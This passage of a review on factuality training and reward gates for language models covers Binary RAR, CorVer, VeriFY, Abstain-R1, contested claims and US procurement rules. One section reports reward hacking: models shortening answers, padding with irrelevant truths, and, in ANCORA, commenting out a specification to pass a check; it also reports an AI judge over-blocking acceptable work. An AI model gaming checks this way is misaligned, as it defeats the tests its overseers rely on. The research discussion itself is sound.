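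4. **Check.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the response and the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

The training program then compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other responses to the same request:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight responses pass, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each of those two and about −0.58 for each of the others. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about facts from that request.

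Binary RAR's reward is all or nothing because partial credit is easy to exploit. A response with eight true claims and two false ones would score 80% on a graded scale. Adding ten trivial truths would raise that to 90% without correcting either false one, but the response would still score 0 under Binary RAR.

Looking for contradictions instead of support makes failed searches less harmful. If none of the passages is relevant, every response gets the same reward, so the model isn't penalised for true claims that the search failed to cover. But the gate isn't fail-closed, so an invented detail about an obscure person can earn the full reward. The gate can also penalise a true statement. If the saved pages included only the first Philippine growth figure of 5.6%, a response giving the revised 5.7% could score 0.

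An explicit "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a right answer. Answering therefore never has a higher expected reward than declining, even when the model is 99% sure. A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, keeps the model answering by penalizing it for moving its output probabilities away from those it started with.

How strong is this counterweight? Treat answering and declining as the only two options, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. The best policy then satisfies

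$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} - \frac{1-p}{\beta}$$

where $q_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answering before and after training. With $p = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for the 8-billion-parameter model, the last term is 50. A model that originally answered 99% of the time should almost never answer. The actual model still answered many questions, so training must have stopped well short of this optimum. Chen, Asai and colleagues did stop early, whenever a score for general ability fell by more than 10%.

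### What Binary RAR changed

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the larger model, the average share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The table shows the larger model's results on short answers when the prompt allowed it to decline. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The shares of right answers, and of declined ones before training, were calculated from the reported error rates and accuracies.

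| Questions | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA | After | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | After | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

Wrong answers fell by 44.4 and 21.7 percentage points, or about 62% and 43% in relative terms. The percentage-point drops appear in the abstract as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers.

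Training reduced the model's right answers on PopQA by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by 44.4. On GPQA, the reductions were 4.6 and 21.7 points. The trained model is therefore better on both tests if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. It still answers too readily for many uses, since 60% of the answers it gave on PopQA were wrong.

The model didn't seem to lose the knowledge behind the answers it withheld. When the prompt required a guess, it answered 20.6% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 20.2% before training. Its average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions rose from 61.6% to 62.2%. The 4-billion-parameter model's errors fell by similar amounts, but its average dropped slightly, from 58.7% to 58.2%.

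Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results when they used Binary RAR as a comparison for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. Scores for long answers from the same two Qwen models showed almost no change. The 8-billion-parameter model's average went from 65.6 to 65.8, although Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 68.1.

Luo and colleagues' score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target. This formula doesn't seem to explain why their results differ from those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In biographies by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chen, Asai and colleagues counted 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 before training and 8.6 out of 13.6 afterwards. With those counts, Luo's score would rise from about 44 to 73 if the target were ten correct claims, and from about 35 to 51 if it were twenty. Luo and colleagues measured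 39.9 before training and 40.1 after. They may have trained with different requests or settings, and they had less reason to tune a rival method, but the large effect on Qwen models needs another independent test.

### A cheaper signal from Wikipedia

Running a 32-billion-parameter checker on every response takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CorVer, a method that replaces the checker with word counts. A 0.5-billion-parameter model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia.

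| Number of matches | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20. The count is therefore informative, but it can't reliably establish whether a sentence is true. It also ignores the relation between subject and object. The false sentence "Mozart was born in Vienna" would probably get the top reward, because Mozart lived there and many passages mention both. A true sentence about a little-known person could get the lowest reward.

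CorVer adds a separate reward for matching a reference answer, to keep training directed at right answers. It penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so guessing is always better than refusing. Consistent with that incentive, average accuracy without retrieved text rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 32.4% to 37.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training took less than a fifth as long as with FSPO, an earlier method that scores each sentence with a neural checker.

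The sentences themselves became only slightly more factual. In the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the supported share of claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The model made more claims per response, while the number of unsupported claims stayed at about 0.25 per response. Fan and colleagues show that a signal that takes little compute can help a model produce more right answers, but their method does not reward the model for declining to answer.

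### Training a model to question its own answer

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFY, which uses fine-tuning instead of rewards but keeps rejected answers in the training text. Each training example is a written check with five stages.

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that probes the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original.
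3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

After training, the model writes the whole check itself. Some of the example answers are false, so the researchers tried excluding them from the loss. "Minimal masking" excludes only the false stages, while "span masking" excludes everything up to the last false stage. The masked text stays in the input, as in step rejection fine-tuning.

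The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on TriviaQA. Knowledge probing is an older method that trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 60.8 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 46.6 | 11.0 | 42.4 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 |
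| VeriFY, span masking | 52.2 | 19.1 | 28.7 |

The best method depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. VeriFY with minimal masking beats the untrained model if the penalty is above about 0.2. Above about 2.1, knowledge probing is better, despite losing many more right answers. Altinisik and colleagues rank the methods by an F1 score, which assumes a fixed balance between errors and lost answers.

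Their explanation for masking is that it stops the model from learning false content. That may be partly right, but in five of the eight models they tested, the version without masking gave fewer wrong answers than the one with minimal masking. Masking more consistently made the models less reluctant to answer.

VeriFY tests whether a model's answers are consistent, so a misconception that the model repeats when a question is rephrased will pass. The choice of training examples may make this worse, because the model never trained on a false answer that it had given consistently. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the check found agreement, or the first answer was wrong and the check found disagreement.

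Checks written for one model also don't work well for another. Qwen2.5 7B declined 29.3% of questions after training on its own checks with minimal masking, but only 0.3% after training on checks from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers attribute this to differences in how model families represent uncertainty. But Gemma 2 2B, which is in the same family as Gemma 2 9B, declined only 4.3% after training on the larger model's checks, so developers should probably generate new checks for each model.

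### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

"I don't know" gives a user little idea of what to do next. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to also identify the missing information when it declines to answer. One of their examples asks for $x^2 + y$ but defines only $x$. Ideally, the model declines and points out that $y$ is undefined.

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
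|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Declines without correctly naming the problem | −1 | 0.3 |
| Declines and correctly names the problem | −1 | 1 |

A response in the correct format earns one more point in every case.

Suppose a model would answer half of answerable questions correctly and would correctly name the problem with 80% of unanswerable ones. With these rewards, declining earns more on average only if the model is at least 64% sure that the question has no answer. Without the −1 for needless abstention, the threshold falls to 37%. In the experiment, the model likewise declined more answerable questions without that penalty (36.2%) than with it (20.4%).

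This reward teaches a model to notice a defective question, not to admit that it lacks a fact. Under the same assumptions, a model with no idea of the answer should still guess unless it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. A lookup system would need a further reward for recognising that the question is fine but the record is missing.

After training, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions on the researchers' own test, up from 9.4%. It both declined and named the problem for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. The original model achieved much of this gain without training when given five worked examples in the prompt, reaching 59.2% and 44.4% on the same two measures.

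Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. A fairer comparison is with a version given the same kind of training but no unanswerable questions, which scored 67.5% and declined only 0.5% of answerable questions. Learning to decline therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points, though that loss may well be acceptable in a system where users act on the answers.

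### Does the model learn truth or the gate's habits?

A rising reward shows only that more responses pass the gate. A model can get more responses through by making fewer claims, making safer claims or using wording that the gate accepts, and researchers have measured or observed each of these.

An all-or-nothing reward makes longer responses riskier. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a response with ten claims passes about 35% of the time, while one with three passes about 73%. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a KL weight of 0.001, a model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. They used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model without this problem, so the right weight probably varies between models. The biographies are a good sign, because the number of claims fell by more than half but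 the number of correct ones hardly changed.

When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that retrieved text supported, the model learned to add true but irrelevant information and to replace details with vague generalities. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of responses, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% under Binary RAR. They also tried rewarding responses that reached 50% supported claims, the share of claims that no passage contradicted, and a factuality rating from 0 to 10. All three gave a worse balance between accuracy and usefulness, and the 0-to-10 rating rewarded styles that the checker happened to score highly.

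Exact matching can reject valid answers, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, so a reward based on it pushes the model towards the wording of the reference answers. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and accept long answers that are wrong.

In *ANCORA* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model had to write programs that met a formal specification. One check looked for the specification in the program's text, and the model learned to pass it by turning part of the specification into a comment, which the computer ignores. The researchers then changed the check to restore the full specification before running the program, and the model improved at the real task.

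A model can also reach correct answers by bad reasoning, which a gate on final answers will miss. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of solutions with a correct final answer failed at least one check on the reasoning. The researchers trained on easy arithmetic problems and tested on harder mathematics. After five rounds, filtering by final answer had raised accuracy only from 45.5% to 46.2%, while also checking the reasoning had raised it to 51.2%. Accuracy rose on problems that the training hadn't used, so the second model had learned more than how to satisfy the checks.

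The best way to detect habits that only help a model pass its training gate is to test it on different problems with a different judge. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B as the checker and measured the results with GPT-4.1 models. Liang and colleagues trained with a 3-billion-parameter checker, made strict so that it would be harder to exploit, and used OpenAI's o4-mini for the final scores. Changing the judge doesn't rule out shared weaknesses in either study. For example, both of Chen and colleagues' checkers compare text with retrieved pages and could accept the same outdated page.

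### Does learning to answer also teach checking?

If training on answers that passed a gate taught a model general judgement, a model that learned to answer better should also get better at spotting wrong answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 model to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each copy judged solutions written by a different model.

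| Parameters | Before training (%) | Trained to answer (%) | Trained to check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to answer didn't make the two smaller models better at checking, and it made one of them worse. The researchers present this as a general asymmetry, but their 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly as much from learning to answer as from learning to check. For small models at least, better answers may not bring better checking.

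Training models to check solutions helped them answer problems. The models trained only to check scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to answer. The largest model trained to check also needed about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. These experiments used reference answers to label each solution as right or wrong, so they still relied on an outside gate.

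*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses no external gate. A Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each problem and checks them itself. In one check, it reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original. In the others, it looks for factual or logical errors and judges whether the solution is correct. A solution enters the training set only if it passes every check five times.

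The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on one mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. The 16.7-point gain in the abstract is the sum of these two gains, which average 8.4 points. Training on unfiltered solutions to programming problems made the model worse than it was before training, so the filter mattered. The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved less, and its score on one difficult science test fell from 12.3% to 11.4%.

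These scores all measure answering, so they don't show whether the model became better at checking. Lee and Liang also warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and overfit to the checker's preferences. The method is probably less suitable for facts than for mathematics, because a model can test a calculation by doing it another way, but more reasoning won't recover a birth date that its weights don't store.

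A correct verdict can come from poor checking. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples in which an untrained checker rejected a wrong solution and then endorsed it in the explanation. If a developer rewards only the verdict, that checker receives full reward despite contradicting itself.

### A small judge of working habits

A developer can also train a judge directly and keep the facts outside its weights. Altronis, a company in Singapore, trained a low-rank adapter for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 under the rule "skill, not facts". The adapter takes a description of a situation in software work, such as an assistant about to send figures without recalculating them, and either approves it or gives a correction.

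The company collected 647 situations in which one person had corrected an AI assistant, removed names, figures and project details, and trained on 570 of them. Early versions blocked too much acceptable work because most of their training examples were violations. About 60% of the current data is acceptable work that looks risky, which serves much the same purpose as Abstain-R1's penalty for needless abstention.

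In the company's own tests, the current version raised no false alarms on 30 acceptable cases and caught all 12 violations. With no errors in $n$ independent cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound $q$ on the true error rate satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

This gives limits of about 9.5% for false alarms and 22% for missed violations. If one situation in ten were a violation, a judge at both limits would catch about 7.8 violations and raise about 8.6 false alarms in every 100 situations, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

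Even those limits are probably too favourable, because the company chose the cases, judged the results and used the same two sets to decide which versions to release. Earlier versions blocked 3, 6 and 2 of the 30 acceptable cases, so the company reached the score of zero after repeatedly selecting versions on the same test. The judge also applies one person's standards to one kind of work.

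## What a gate can decide when a question is contested

A gate for facts, like Altronis's judge, applies standards that somebody chose. Hardly anyone objects when the standard is a statistics agency's figure for economic growth, but people do object when credible sources disagree. How much a gate can still settle then depends on why the sources disagree.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Question | Why the sources disagree | What would settle it |
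|---|---|---|
| How fast did the Philippine economy grow in 2024? | One source is out of date | The statistics agency's latest revision |
| What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin? | The sources give figures for different years | Knowing which year the user means |
| Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment? | Economists disagree about the evidence | Better evidence, if anyone can get it |
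| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | People weigh the gains and losses differently | No amount of evidence |

Only the two minimum-wage questions are truly contested, because the first two have an agreed way to reach an answer.

For the growth rate, the gate's designer can follow the agency's revision policy, and the answers that pass are safe to train on as long as somebody keeps the reference up to date, which is easy to neglect. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined 50 cases where an automatic checker disagreed with a test set's labels, and found that the label was wrong or unreliable in 28 of them, sometimes because the answer had gone out of date.

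The population question is one of Liu and colleagues' examples of ambiguity. Two figures can both be right, so a gate with a single reference number would reject a correct answer. If the gate requires a year in the statement, it can compare each figure with the record for that year. The training examples should then include the year or a clarifying question to the user. Otherwise the model learns to guess what the user meant.

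Some ambiguities can't be resolved from any record. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit. One user had written that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping periods altogether, and only the user could have told them which was meant. Joseph and colleagues conclude that fact-checking in medicine should be a conversation, because a verdict means little until someone has established what the claim means.

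A lookup on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment can return good studies on both sides. A gate like MiniCheck would pass both "it reduces employment" and "it doesn't", while a gate that checks for contradictions would reject both. If the designer uses a single research review as the reference, one answer passes and the other fails, and training then teaches the model the review's conclusion as fact. A gate may be able to check the answer to a narrower question, such as whether employment fell in one city after a particular increase. On the general question, a gate could at most be justified in passing a statement that the evidence is mixed.

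Evidence can't settle the last question at all. Suppose everyone agreed that a rise would give 1,000 workers another $2,000 a year and cost 20 workers their jobs. One person could support the rise and another oppose it without either making a factual mistake. A gate can check the pay and job figures, but it can check "the government should raise it" only against somebody's opinion. Training on answers that match that opinion would teach the model a political position the same way it teaches a growth rate.

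Many questions mix facts and values. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated. It strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, although some of the documents it had retrieved described exceptions. A gate could catch the missing exceptions, but it could not decide whether healthy people have a duty to get vaccinated for the sake of others.

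Someone also has to decide which kind of disagreement a question involves, and people can dispute that decision too. If a designer treated the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open question because a few documents deny it, the gate would withhold a well-established answer. Bąba and Chudziak propose an order for checking argument graphs that might help, with exact checks first, then a language model for whatever those checks can't decide, and people for the rest. They haven't tested the whole sequence, and it would send contested questions to a person without settling whose judgement counts.

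### Choosing the reference

The argument against gating a contested claim directly has two premises.

1. A gate needs a reference to compare the claim with.
2. When a question is contested, the choice of reference is part of the dispute.

If both are true, the gate's verdict applies a choice that somebody made and that one side of the dispute has reason to reject.

Some checks seem to be exceptions to the first premise. VeriFY, for example, checks only consistency, so one side's answer to a disputed question passes if the model keeps repeating it. In effect, the model's own weights are the reference, and the training text determined which side's answer the model is more likely to give.

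The second premise would fail if a designer could choose the reference by a neutral rule. One candidate is to accept only randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance and are generally treated as strong evidence in medicine. Joseph and colleagues gave their experts only summaries of such trials, and they point out that a trial of smoking would be unethical. A gate that stored only trials would therefore have to return "unverifiable" for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, which other kinds of study have established. Much of the dispute among economists about the minimum wage is also about which kinds of study to trust, so a rule for selecting studies may largely determine the answer.

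Some references are still better than others. A designer can give good reasons for choosing a review that covers all the studies and explains its methods over a lobby group's press release. But the gate adds nothing to those reasons, because Solatorio's soundness proof would still hold if the record came from the lobby group.

Training a model on the gate's verdicts makes the choice of review harder to find and to undo. A reader can check which review the gate used, but the model may give that review's conclusion without naming the review. If the developer later replaces the review in the store, the old conclusion stays in the weights until somebody retrains the model.

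### Checking who said it

A designer can avoid much of this problem by having the gate check attributed statements instead of the claims themselves. Suppose a labour ministry estimates that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 20,000 jobs and a university group estimates 2,000. "The ministry estimates that the rise would eliminate 20,000 jobs" is true if the ministry published that estimate, whatever later happens to employment. The gate can check the number, the source and the date, and both estimates can pass without the designer choosing between them.

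Attributed statements are also better training material. A model trained on them learns to name a source and copy its figure without learning that either estimate is correct. The statements also stay true for longer. For example, "The agency first put growth in 2024 at 5.6%" was still true after the agency revised the figure.

The designer still has to choose which sources to put in the store. If the store has the ministry's estimate but not the university's, every statement in a one-sided answer will pass. Even with both in the store, a model may mention only one. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, discusses this kind of cherry-picking as a problem for truthfulness standards. A rule that the answer must report every estimate in the store would catch this omission, but it wouldn't detect that a source is missing from the store. Anyone who gains control of the store can also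 change what the gate accepts.

The sources also need weights. Liu and colleagues' metric is a partial attempt at this. It splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Let $D^+$ be the documents that support a claim and $D^-$ those that contradict it. One of the two scores is the share of claims for which neither set is empty. The other is the average over all claims of

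$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Lower scores are better. In one example, four of an answer's six claims had documents both supporting and contradicting them, so the answer's first score was 0.67. The same answer would have scored full marks on FActScore, because at least one document supported each claim.

The second score is 0.1 for a nine-to-one split and 0.5 for an even split, but it counts documents rather than independent evidence. If nine documents are news reports of the ministry's estimate and the tenth is the university's paper, there are only two estimates, and they conflict.

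A balanced answer can also mislead. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, to encourage answers that acknowledge conflicts. "Some sources link smoking to lung cancer, while others dispute it" would therefore probably get a perfect score of 0, even if 99 documents supported the link and one denied it. The sentence is accurate about the documents but gives readers the wrong impression of how evenly they divide. "Nearly all researchers agree" would be better, but a gate would need a list of the researchers who count to check it, and someone would again have to choose that list.

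"The ministry found", "the ministry claims" and "the ministry admits" all pass the same numerical check, but they suggest different things about whether to believe the figure. A "verified" mark next to any of them could lead a reader to think somebody had confirmed the job losses, so a mark reading "quoted accurately" would be safer.

A system that attributes contested claims to their sources doesn't have to decide which claim is right, but it still has to choose which sources to include and how to present them. Attribution helps because a reader who sees that an estimate comes from a ministry can discount it or look for another. But it doesn't help much when the user needs a decision rather than a list of opinions.

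### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers are another possible reference. Their verdicts would be most useful if different checkers agreed, and they seem to agree much more reliably on clear claims than on borderline ones.

*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites work by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral in which fact-checking organisations usually agreed very closely. The paper compares Twitter (now X) users who wrote for Community Notes, a feature that lets volunteers add corrections to posts, with users who replied to posts with links to fact-checking websites. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on 80.2% of the posts that both had checked, and matched much more often on posts judged misleading than on the rest.

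Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each group independently called 80% of posts misleading, their verdicts would match on 68%. People also choose which posts to check, and both groups are more likely to check a glaring falsehood than a subtle exaggeration.

Agreement is lower when experts have to judge whatever claims an article happens to contain. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reporting by AI systems, measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

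$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The experts' alpha for checking claims was 0.39, so they disagreed about 61% as much as they would have by chance.

The researchers used a language model as a judge, and senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that it had called false but other experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A strict checker would fail it, but a lenient one might pass it as close enough. Training a model on either verdict would also teach it a standard of precision.

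Joseph and colleagues' clinical experts appear to have agreed even less. Their overall verdicts on the five claims in the last round had a kappa of 0.124 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). But 20 of the 25 verdicts were that none of the trials was relevant, and all five experts gave that verdict on three of the claims. When one label is this common, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is fairly high, because experts choosing at random in the same proportions would agree at least 64% of the time.

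The experts therefore often agreed that the evidence didn't address the claim. For instance, no trial had tested whether grapefruit interferes with a particular epilepsy drug. A gate that can return "unverifiable" would match the experts on many such claims. When the experts could add an opinion from their clinical knowledge, their agreement (kappa) fell to −0.184, slightly worse than chance, although this result comes from only five claims, too few to generalise from.

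A designer could give more weight to fact-checkers with better records. *FACTors* (2025) describes such a system, by Amri and Aïmeur, which averages a claim's ratings, weighted by each fact-checker's past performance. If a checker with a weight of 0.9 rates a claim true (1) and one with a weight of 0.5 rates it false (0), the weighted average is 0.64. But to compile these records, someone has to know which past verdicts were right. A good record on clear claims may be weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones, and nobody can compile a record for questions of value.

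### Who should set the standard

*Truthful AI* proposes institutions to judge whether AI systems are truthful. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on its statements afterwards. They would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. On disputed questions such as the effects of a minimum wage, the standard could allow statements that the system makes without confidence.

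Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. The body could also keep enforcing an accepted view after new evidence has undermined it. They suggest having several bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on systems such as Wikipedia and prediction markets.

Whether several bodies are safer than one depends on how a designer combines their verdicts. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is about 41%, and one is enough to block a statement if all five must approve it, or to let a statement through if any single approval is sufficient. If a majority decides, at least three bodies must be captured, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and a government that can put pressure on one body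 can often put pressure on all five.

Relying on a single official or expert source is simpler, and it makes a named institution responsible for correcting errors. This works well when the institution uses a published method and has little stake in the result, as when a statistics agency measures a growth rate. A finance department is a less suitable source on how much of that growth the government caused, partly because it has a stake in the answer.

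A third approach is to accept only what people from opposing groups both accept. Community Notes uses this approach to choose which notes to show. In simplified form, its algorithm predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + h_u + h_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $h_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $h_n$ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. The algorithm infers the viewpoints $f_u$ and $f_n$ from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to declare a political side. If only one side likes a note, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for its good ratings and $h_n$ stays low. A note can appear only if its $h_n$ is high enough.

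A correction to a date could pass this test, but a verdict on the minimum wage probably wouldn't. Showing nothing is often reasonable when a question is contested. However, the gate could pass a false statement if both sides share a mistake, and it would withhold a true one if one side rejects a well-established fact. Someone also has to decide who may rate, and the gate needs ratings from many people, so it suits claims that come up often better than the new sentences a model writes for each user.

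### Official definitions in the United States

The US government has written a standard of truthfulness into its purchasing rules. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

"Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

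The clause on uncertainty suits an open dispute, since a model could satisfy it by reporting both estimates of the job losses. But the order doesn't say how to decide which information is "reliable". One of its examples of bias, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, is a plain factual matter. Elsewhere the order takes a position on a contested subject by counting the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although researchers still disagree about how much either one explains. A model that summarised this research accurately could follow the first principle and still appear to break the second.

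*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget office, repeats the truth-seeking wording but leaves out "such as DEI". Under the guidance, agencies that develop their own small language models should also document how they trained and evaluated them. An agency that wants more detail from a vendor can ask for the instructions that govern a model's answers when information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation", which lets the agency see the vendor's choices without dictating them. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it.

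The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since adopted looser wording. Its final clause, dated 28 September 2026, replaced the earlier principles with a single duty, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must still acknowledge uncertainty, according to the text quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may also test models for "truthfulness" and "unsolicited ideological content". MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is due to follow.

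Critics interviewed by Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* asked who decides. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version much less harmful, but said an administration could still interpret it broadly to advance a political agenda. Evans and colleagues described the same danger of capture, but for an evaluation body rather than a purchasing contract.

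The Pentagon has kept both of the original principles. In its guidance of 20 October 2026, it calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). For disputed outputs, the guidance gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains. If the dispute is about a growth rate, the contractor can point to the agency's record. If it is about the minimum wage, the contractor can show that the model quoted its sources accurately, but would still have to persuade the department that the sources were chosen fairly.

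## How retrieval systems perform when sources disagree

Even fairly chosen sources can disagree. A model can resolve a conflict by picking one answer, or report it by telling the reader that the sources differ. For example, it should use an agency's revised growth figure instead of the one it replaced, but it should report both figures when two estimates of minimum-wage job losses differ. Tests of how models handle conflicts differ mainly in where the conflict comes from. In some, researchers plant false documents among true ones, while in others a search engine returns real pages that disagree.

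### Planted errors and a debate between agents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with one to three right answers each. For example, Michael Jordan's year of birth is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor. Each answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, the researchers also added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a false one, such as 1998, and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality.

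A response counts as correct only if it gives every right answer and none of the planted false ones. Under this rule, a model with an 80% chance of finding each of two right answers and an 80% chance of leaving out a false one would succeed only about 51% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a method, MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate the answer.

1. **Read separately.** Each document goes to its own agent, a copy of the model that sees only the question and that document. The agent writes an answer.
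2. **Combine.** An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. **Reconsider.** Each agent reads the joint answer and the explanation, then keeps or changes its own answer.
4. **Stop.** The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator then writes the final answer.

Reading the documents separately keeps the professor's single document from being overlooked among several about the basketball player. The table compares the debate with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval has planted errors and one right answer per question, while AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no planted errors.

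| Model | Method | FaithEval (%) | AmbigDocs (%) | RAMDocs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | One prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Debate | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Debate | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

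The debate helped a lot when the documents had only one kind of problem, but on RAMDocs Llama gained only 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Much of the benefit came from the aggregator. Removing it lowered Llama's score on FaithEval by 19 points, while stopping the debate after one round lowered it by only 5.3.

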